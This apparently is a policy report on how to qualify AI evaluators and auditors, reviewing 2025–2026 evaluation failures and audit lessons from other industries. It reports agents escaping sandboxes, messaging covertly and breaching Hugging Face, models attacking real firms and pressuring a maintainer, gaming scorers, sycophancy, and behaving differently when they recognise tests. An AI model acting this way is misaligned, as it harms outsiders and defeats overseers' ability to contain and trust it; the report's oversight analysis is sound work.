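A qualification applies to a particular grader with particular instructions, used on a particular kind of model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) treats the grader and its instructions as a unit, describing the judge as a "model-prompt pair". Zhang's results show why an evaluator who rewords the instructions should repeat the validation. An update to the grader is also a reason to repeat it, even if the supplier keeps the same product name.

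After either kind of change, the evaluator can rerun the grader on transcripts that people have already labelled, which takes little work. It can also use the tool described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026). The tool edits answers and checks whether the scores stay the same when the meaning does and change when the meaning changes.

Changing the tested model requires more work because the new model's answers may not resemble those in the old transcripts. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one grader's accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another. People therefore have to label some of the new model's responses. If each label takes two minutes, three labels for each of 1,000 transcripts take 100 hours, or about four working days for each of three people. That is as long as SecureBio had for its whole assessment of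 OpenAI's Astra model. An evaluator with so little time would have to use a smaller sample and accept less certainty about its grader.

Readers can tell whether a grader's qualification is current only if the evaluator records what it tested. Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that lists the grader's exact version, the date of the check and its results. The International Network also advises evaluators to keep the grader's own logs, so that people can later identify which verdicts a faulty version affected.

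### Testing a model that is more capable than its evaluator

Comparing a grader with human labels works only if people can recognise the fault. Suppose a very capable model hides sabotage in 100 pieces of code, and expert reviewers notice it in 70. A grader that found the same 70 would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%. A better grader that found all 100 would appear to have raised 30 false alarms, so an evaluator might reject it.

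To avoid this, the evaluator can use cases where it knows the answer without relying on a reviewer's judgment. Pombal and colleagues checked answers by running the code, and an examiner who plants sabotage knows it is there. But the most worrying faults may be ones that nobody can plant convincingly or check by running a program.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, though their February 2025 study does not cover current models. If the pattern has continued, a highly capable grader may understand a capable model's work but overlook the mistakes it would have made itself. A weaker grader from another model family may not understand the work at all. An evaluator could use both and send their disagreements to a person, though this would not catch faults that both missed.

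### What people still need to check

The best argument for AI graders is the amount of work. At two minutes each, 100,000 transcripts would take a person more than 3,300 hours to read. AI graders don't get tired, and some agree with people about as closely as people agree with each other. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared severity scores for models' reasoning on 80 samples and found a correlation of 0.80 between AI graders and people, compared with 0.74 between people. The sample was small, but the result suggests that replacing a competent AI grader with a single human reader would not always improve the verdicts.

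People are most useful where the AI system's instructions may be wrong or incomplete. In the hospital example, an AI grader could have marked all of the March auditor's several thousand transcripts correctly, and the safeguards would still have failed in September. A person reading them might have noticed that none contained a long conversation. The International Network warns that automation can also push evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score, and recommends periodic human review alongside automated tests.

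A rule that requires only "human review" would be too vague, because a person who checks only the flagged transcripts will never find one that the grader missed. Reviewers should also read a random sample of the transcripts the grader cleared. If they read 300 of 10,000 cleared transcripts and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are harmful. This is a good check against a grader that has failed completely, but up to about 100 harmful transcripts could remain. Even one might be too many if the harmful behavior could help someone make a biological weapon. Evaluators who need more assurance have to plant examples of that behavior among the transcripts and count how many the grader and the reviewers find.

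## Have evaluations and audits caught the serious failures of 2025 and 2026?

In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to shelve a model it had planned to release. This is the clearest publicly known case from 2025 and 2026 of an evaluation finding a serious fault and changing a decision. In the other prominent cases, the developer released the model despite its testers' unease, staff noticed a problem and let the test continue, or the test harmed outsiders.

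Most of the evaluators were experienced and had close access to the models, so the failures were mainly in other skills. The table's last column is a judgment based on the developers' and investigators' own accounts.

| Case | Who ran the tests | What happened | Would more competence have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | No test measured the fault, and OpenAI overruled some testers' unease | Yes, in choosing tests and weighing the results |
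| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | OpenAI | The test caused harm after staff had seen warning signs | Yes, in containing the test and responding to alerts |
| Breaches disclosed in July and August 2026 | Irregular, for Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI | The tests caused harm that some developers found only months later | Yes, in checking the network beforehand |
| Cyber tests, July 2026 | Britain's AI Security Institute | The test revealed new behaviour but exposed outsiders to it | Yes, in limiting and monitoring internet access |
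| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI | The tests found a fault and OpenAI shelved the release | Apparently not |

### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

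OpenAI's testers found the fault before the public could use the model, and the company abandoned a planned release because of it. But outsiders cannot tell how hard the fault was to find. OpenAI had spent the summer investigating agents that exceeded their limits, so its testers had good reason to look for this problem. Outsiders can also infer little from one success about what share of faults the tests catch, because they don't know how many others the tests missed.

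### A user trial that may have rewarded the fault

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company recognised the problem within days and began restoring an earlier version on 28 April.

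OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the sycophantic update. It had run automated tests, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test and trial results and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

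The user trial was poorly suited to settling the question because people often like a model that agrees with them, so sycophancy could have raised the model's score. OpenAI had also begun training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and believes this probably made the sycophancy worse. Because the trial and the ratings both measured what users liked, the trial could not correct the bias in the ratings.

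Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and the user trial over the experts. Blocking a release whenever any expert felt uneasy would cause many false alarms, but OpenAI could have delayed the update long enough to design a test for what worried the experts. For example, evaluators could have asked the old and new versions to assess the same bad business plans, then compared how often each praised them.

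The update also combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. An evaluator who approved each change separately could have run every test correctly and still missed the fault. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

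### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the models from the internet and other systems, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Agents running on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. They obtained passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of code.

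The OpenAI technical report on the incident shows that staff had several chances to intervene:

- In May, agents in training began using a shared software store to leave messages for one another. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission, and around then an internal team noticed both problems.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.
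- On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and added restrictions, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know how significant the messages were.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents reached the internet the next day, and the breach of Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July.
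- On 19 July, another alert started the investigation that connected OpenAI's agents to the breach. Hugging Face had announced it three days earlier.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals. Its monitoring detected trouble, so the failure was largely in its response. A competence test that only counted the faults an evaluator found would have given OpenAI's responders credit for 27 June. To test the response as well, an examiner could stage a harmless escape during an evaluation and see whether staff stopped the run and told someone with the authority to keep it stopped.

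In an outside assessment between February and March 2026, METR studied how agents might go wrong inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. This gave OpenAI a reason to take unauthorised messages between agents seriously, though the company could not have learned from it which weakness its agents would exploit in July.

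### What the outside investigators could establish

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

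The investigators also concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the solutions to their tasks online. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to make the scorer pass them anyway. If this is right, better protection for the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

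More time and data greatly improved the investigation. The original plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices, and the investigators started with about 285 transcripts selected by OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied a much broader set of 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the first set. They substantially revised their report after each return. An equally skilled evaluator limited to two days would have published a less complete account.

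Even so, the investigators could not run the research model responsible for most of the activity. Their scope also excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate, so their report does not settle whether staff should have stopped the test in June. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar incidents. In this case, the investigators could interview staff and read most of the transcripts.

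Many transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They thought an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the available time without AI.

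### An open connection that nobody had checked

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found that Claude had broken into real systems in six of those runs, which Anthropic grouped into three incidents.

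All three cases involved test environments from Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models for several developers. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained credentials and database access. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the last case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

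Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The evidence had been in Anthropic's records for months, and Anthropic identified all three incidents within two days of starting to look. The two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed the intrusions either.

Other developers used the same contractor. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models attacked a real website whose name matched a fictional target in an Irregular test. Meta also confirmed that one of its models breached a company during an Irregular evaluation, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Independent evaluators often specialise, so a few firms may test most of the leading models. A mistake at one of them can then affect several developers, which is a reason to hold these firms to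 a higher standard.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* stresses that the problem was hard to spot. The company typically had 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Ordinary monitoring tools helped little because the models were supposed to carry out attacks, which filled the logs with suspicious activity.

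These difficulties help explain why nobody noticed the breaches in the logs. They are a weaker excuse for the open connection, because an evaluator can check for one before a test by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox. Anthropic lists careful checks of all internet access first among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Justin Elze of the security firm TrustedSec told The Record that monitoring was "a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services".

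### When the evaluator leaves the internet on

The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes 122 runs in July 2026 that tested seven models on two simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the person in charge to accept it. That person refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

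The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff ended all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because there was no system for monitoring this evaluation as it ran. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

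The evaluation did reveal something important, because AISI had never before seen a model try to deceive real people in this way without specific prompting. But it put some of the risk on people who had never agreed to take part, and a better-contained test with simulated people might have revealed the same behaviour.

The two sets of runs also show why evaluators need different kinds of monitoring for common and rare problems. A reviewer who read 30 of AISI's 122 transcripts at random would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the ten bad runs. With 30 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, the chance of seeing one of the six bad ones would have been about 1 in 800, and raising it to 95% would have meant reading about 55,000 transcripts. An automatic alarm that sounds whenever a supposedly isolated machine contacts the internet would take far less work.

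### Why containment belongs in a competence threshold

An evaluator can find faults well and still run a dangerous test, so a regulator should set a separate pass mark for containment. An examiner could give the evaluator a sandbox with several known openings and count how many it finds before the test begins. The staged escape described earlier would show whether the evaluator can also stop a test that goes wrong.

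The organisations involved have proposed similar measures for their own work. AISI will require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, monitor tests as they run and check that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Anthropic wants to hold test environments, including those of outside vendors, to the same security standard as any other system its models run in. OpenAI is reviewing how it and outside testers agree on a test's scope, its isolation and the conditions for stopping it.

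Stricter containment can make a test less realistic. Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that a test without it may understate what a model could help them do. An evaluator could then clear a dangerous model. Giving agents only the specific tools they need, or copies of real websites, would avoid some of this problem. But a convincing copy takes work to build, and few evaluators can build one in 72 hours.

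A threshold also cannot demand perfect containment. In the Hugging Face breach, agents exploited weaknesses in the software store that its developer had not known about, so no ordinary checklist would have included them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A reasonable minimum would be to close known openings, have an alarm that still works if the sandbox fails, and give someone on duty the authority to stop the test. The July breach might still have begun under these rules, but staff would have had a much better chance of ending it sooner.

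The requirement should also depend on the type of evaluation. An evaluator who asks a chatbot a fixed set of questions needs far less containment than one who gives an agent hacking tools. Applying the same rule to both would exclude small evaluators without making anyone safer.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Several of these evaluations contained mistakes that made them less accurate as well as less safe. ExploitGym included impossible tasks, which a model would fail however capable it was. The agents also worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents could have passed just by submitting these codes, but that they wrongly assumed OpenAI would check how they had obtained them. The same test could therefore have understated one model's ability and overstated another's.

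AISI's test had a similar problem. In some runs, the instructions misled the agent into concluding that it could not finish the task without exceeding its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more extreme methods, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. So checking that each task has a legitimate solution is partly a safety measure.

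Widely used benchmarks have had serious errors too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84%. If a developer had planned to add safeguards at 85%, it might not have added them.

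The audit also found that some of the problems had appeared in leading models' training data, which can raise scores. The two errors do not reliably cancel out, because they affect different problems and models. In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, after finding errors in 42% of its problems. Specialists had created both benchmarks, so questions and answers need to be checked even when experts wrote them.

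Cheating makes scores harder to interpret even when the questions are sound. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026, it warned that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was not robust because the model had cheated.

Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 70% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the evaluator excludes the tasks it cheated on. The model is above the 50% line under two of these rules and below it under the other. None of the three is obviously right, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. An evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and also report the success rates under the other two.

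### Models that recognise or misjudge a test

A clean result is weaker evidence of safety if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, a clean verdict from an auditor with 90% sensitivity left a 1.2% chance of a fault. If faulty models recognise half of all audits and hide the fault whenever they do, the auditor's sensitivity falls to 45%, and the chance of a fault after a clean verdict rises to about 6%. This happens without any change in the auditor's skill, and readers can't detect it from the verdict.

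The summer's incidents show that a model can also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. Mythos 5 noted in its written reasoning that publishing malicious software would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026, that everything around it was a simulation, and went ahead. An evaluator who saw only this run could not tell whether the model would do the same in ordinary use.

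The models' beliefs about the test do not fully explain their behaviour. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that the system it was attacking was real, but it never stopped for that reason. The newest of the three models did stop, which Anthropic finds encouraging, though it cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

A model's behaviour can also change greatly with the software and instructions around it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The lower rate benefits ChatGPT's users but makes the fault harder to find. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs under test conditions and 0.1% under ordinary ones, an evaluator who ran 100 tests under ordinary conditions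 would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The fault could still appear many times among millions of users.

Evaluators therefore have reason to test models both with fewer safeguards, to see what they might do, and under ordinary conditions, to see how often users are likely to encounter that behaviour. Neither kind of test solves the problem of a model detecting that it is being tested.

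### Why nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases

Published incidents probably make evaluators look worse than they are. When testers find a fault and the developer quietly fixes it, the public may never hear about it, whereas a breach of another company is hard to keep secret. Suppose audits catch 90 faults and miss ten, and the public learns about one of the catches and five of the misses. The audits caught 90% of all the faults, but only 17% of the ones the public knows about.

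Many failures also remain hidden. Irregular declined to say whether any clients besides Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Irregular's later account didn't give a total number of incidents. Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and other developers may not have searched as thoroughly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions, but that count depends partly on how hard people look, since METR adds cases as it finds them.

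People also disagree about how to count incidents. Anthropic reported three incidents in six runs. Irregular says its clients' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disputed this in The Record. The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, covers the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases together. AISI's July tests could count as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions.

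Anthropic and AISI at least reported how many runs they had reviewed, so readers can calculate how often the problem occurred in those tests. Developers could likewise report each year how many audits they commissioned, how many serious faults the auditors found, and how many others were discovered only later. A regulator could then estimate the share of serious faults that audits catch, although the estimate would be too high because some faults would remain undiscovered.

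## What do audits in other industries show about competence rules?

Most competence rules for AI auditors are too new to have a track record. Auditors of factories, company accounts and medical devices have worked under such rules for much longer, and researchers, regulators and courts have checked some of their work.

### Certified auditors who reported false readings

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit with measurements of their air and water pollution.

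The state already had a competence threshold. Each private audit team had four members with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and at least two of them needed a year's experience in environmental management. The regulator recertified teams every two years and could decertify any that filed inaccurate reports. No audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

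But the plants chose and paid their auditors. The plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical plant in the study cost around 40,000. For the lower amount, many auditors probably didn't take all the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
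- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

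Near the end of the trial, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the standard for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 41% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where they would attract little attention.

Across all pollutants, about 44% of the back-check readings at these plants were over the limit, compared with about 16% of the auditors' readings, so the auditors reported at most about 35% of the violations. Under the new system, auditors reported at most about 86% by the same calculation. False reports of compliance fell by roughly 80%.

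Nobody's qualifications had changed. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when it worked under the new one. These auditors could evidently measure pollution, but under the old system they had little reason to do it honestly. The trial shows that a credential and the threat of losing it were not enough to ensure honest reporting. It does not show that the degrees were useless, because every team had them and someone without training might have measured badly under either system.

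Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit, so the dirtiest plants risked the most from an honest report. AI developers appear to risk less, since few of the adverse findings in the Belfer Center's report led to binding action.

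Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments had their own effect, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also warn that the benefits might fade after two years, for example if back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

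### What training and experience add

The Gujarat trial could not compare well-trained auditors with poorly trained ones. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) come closer to making this comparison in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*. They analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one large auditing company carried out between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers to international brands followed rules on matters such as child labour, working hours, pay and fire safety, and reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

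| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| One more training course for the team's best-trained member | 0.14 more |
| At least one team member with a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| Supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer (8%) |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer (4%) |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 0.35 more (6%) |
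| Mixed team, compared with all-male | Nearly 0.5 more (7%) |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more, but possibly due to chance |

The courses taught specific skills, such as how to spot falsified payroll records. About seven extra courses added one violation to the average report. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree, so the study provides little evidence about people with no higher education.

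Experience initially had a larger effect. The estimates imply that a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the company would report roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one. The benefit of each additional year shrank and disappeared after about nine years. Short and colleagues had predicted this levelling off, partly because experienced inspectors may use more discretion about which violations to report.

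These findings are correlations, since nobody assigned the auditors at random. The researchers compared audits of the same factory over time, which removes lasting differences between factories. The company told them it chose teams mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. This makes it less likely that better-trained teams went to worse factories, but does not rule it out.

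The larger problem is that nobody knew how many violations each factory really had. If one team reports seven and another reports six, the first may have found one more, or may have recorded something trivial that the other let pass. The study therefore cannot measure sensitivity or false alarms. Its count also gives a blocked fire exit the same weight as missing first-aid supplies. Short and colleagues mention a factory in Pakistan where a fire killed hundreds of workers in 2012, weeks after auditors had certified its working conditions. Locked exits and barred windows, which violated the standard the auditors had applied, trapped some of the victims.

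Who paid for the audit mattered much less here than the combined changes did in Gujarat. This may be because international buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid could not easily switch to a more lenient auditor. If so, a regulator should worry more about developers choosing their auditors than about developers paying them.

### Licensed accountants under inspection

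Auditors of American listed companies have professional licences, and an outside body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), also inspects their work. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

The PCAOB's most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor had not gathered enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. In its inspection report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) stresses that most such deficiencies do not necessarily mean the company's accounts were materially misstated. The rate therefore measures how carefully auditors work, but it does not directly measure how many false accounts they miss.

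By this measure, licensed auditors often fall short. The deficiency rate across all inspected firms was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These figures may overstate the problem, because inspections focus on selected audits and areas of risk. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, warns in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that the results may not represent a firm's work as a whole or be comparable from year to year.

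The four largest firms (the Big Four) now have much lower deficiency rates. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports a combined rate of 8% for 2025, ranging from 5% at Deloitte and Ernst & Young to 13% at KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. All six employ licensed accountants and follow the same auditing standards, so licensing is a poor guide to which firm does more careful work.

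It is much less clear that inspection caused the improvement. The Big Four's deficiency rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022 and 2023, even though the PCAOB was inspecting them throughout. It then fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. The PCAOB credited its own "focused efforts" for the 2024 fall, but as the regulator it has an interest in taking credit.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the inspectors may have become more lenient. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been between 14% and 17%. Meanwhile, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff. The article calls this explanation speculative because the inspection process is confidential. Firms can challenge draft findings before publication,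 but outsiders cannot argue at that stage that the findings are too lenient.

The deficiency rate can fall because audits improve, inspectors become more lenient, or the selection of audits they inspect changes. A regulator that judged AI auditors only by reviewing their files would face the same problem. Planted faults would provide a more consistent measure, because an examiner could reuse some secret test items each year and see whether auditors found more of them.

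The PCAOB gives audit firms a reason to improve between inspections by keeping its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months and publishing them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then, as it explains in its report on KPMG (PCAOB, 2026). An AI regulator could do the same with auditors, although 12 months would be a long time to hide a weakness from people relying on their conclusions.

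### The breast implants that a certifier approved

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial-grade silicone. Its notified body, the large German certifier TÜV Rheinland, had certified PIP's quality management system and the implants' design file, according to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*. The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies for some high-risk products.

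TÜV maintained that it was responsible for inspecting the manufacturing process and had never been responsible for checking the implants, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reports. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly supported this view in 2017, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*. French criminal courts also found that TÜV was a victim of PIP's fraud.

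In 2018, however, France's highest civil court ruled that a notified body must act when it has evidence that a manufacturer may be breaking the rules, as Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains. In 2021, an appeals court found TÜV liable. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the judges said TÜV should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP had bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it had made.

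This check needs purchase records and simple arithmetic. If a company buys enough approved gel for 10,000 implants and makes 40,000, it must have filled the other 30,000 with something else. A bookkeeper might find the fraud in an afternoon, while a chemist with a doctorate would miss it if nobody asked for the invoices.

The courts took years to settle who was responsible. A French court ordered TÜV to pay compensation in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it in 2015, and hundreds of women were told to return the money they had received. A 2021 decision covering more than 13,000 women was the first by an appeals court to hold TÜV liable (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, 2021). France's highest court was still ruling on the certifier's duties in 2024 (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

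The scandal helped bring about tougher European rules, according to the Jersey Evening Post. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sets detailed qualifications for notified bodies' staff. For example, those who review a device's technical file generally need a relevant degree and four years of professional experience, including two with the type of device or technology they assess. Notified bodies must also visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product.

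The new visits and sample tests address the PIP fraud more directly than the staff qualifications do. An AI developer could commit a similar fraud by giving the auditor a safer version of a model than the one it releases. To catch this, the auditor would need to compare the two versions, and a rule would have to give it the right to do so. An examiner could plant a discrepancy in a set of company records to test whether auditors think to make such checks.

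### Would a market for AI verifiers repeat the credit-rating failure?

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a licensed market for AI oversight. The government would set safety outcomes and license private verifiers to check whether developers achieved them. Developers that chose to take part would receive some protection from lawsuits, and a verifier that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, supports a similar plan. Supporters hope competition would push verifiers to find better ways to measure safety.

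Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks that AI auditors would compete to be quick and cheap. His main example is the credit-rating agencies, which told investors how risky packages of loans were before the financial crash of 2008. The government had certified the agencies, but the banks that sold the loans paid them. If one agency would not give a package the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant one. The penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost business immediately.

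Scholl adds that customers may not correct the problem. People who buy a building want it to meet the fire code, but because much of the risk from an AI product falls on others, its buyers may see light oversight as a sign that the developer cares about useful features.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* does not respond to Scholl directly, but it argues for the institutions that such a market would need: accreditation for organisations and individuals, rules on conflicts of interest, shared standards and clear liability. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients cannot tell which evaluators can do the work, even when their LinkedIn profiles "sound amazing". Accreditation would help honest clients choose, but it would do less about clients that want a lenient auditor, because they could look for the most lenient firm on the approved list, as Gujarat's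 plants apparently did.

The threat of losing a licence could discourage auditors from being lenient, but only if the regulator is willing to carry it out. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. In AI, the loss of one specialist evaluator might leave nobody to test a particular risk, so the best-known firms could expect to be forgiven.

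Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier, and California's advisers have proposed letting officials assign auditors. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. The second year in Gujarat suggests a solution, since auditors there could not compete to please the plants but could earn more by being accurate. An AI regulator could likewise give more work or higher fees to auditors who did well on planted faults, but it would also have to penalise false alarms.

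### How far the lessons apply to AI

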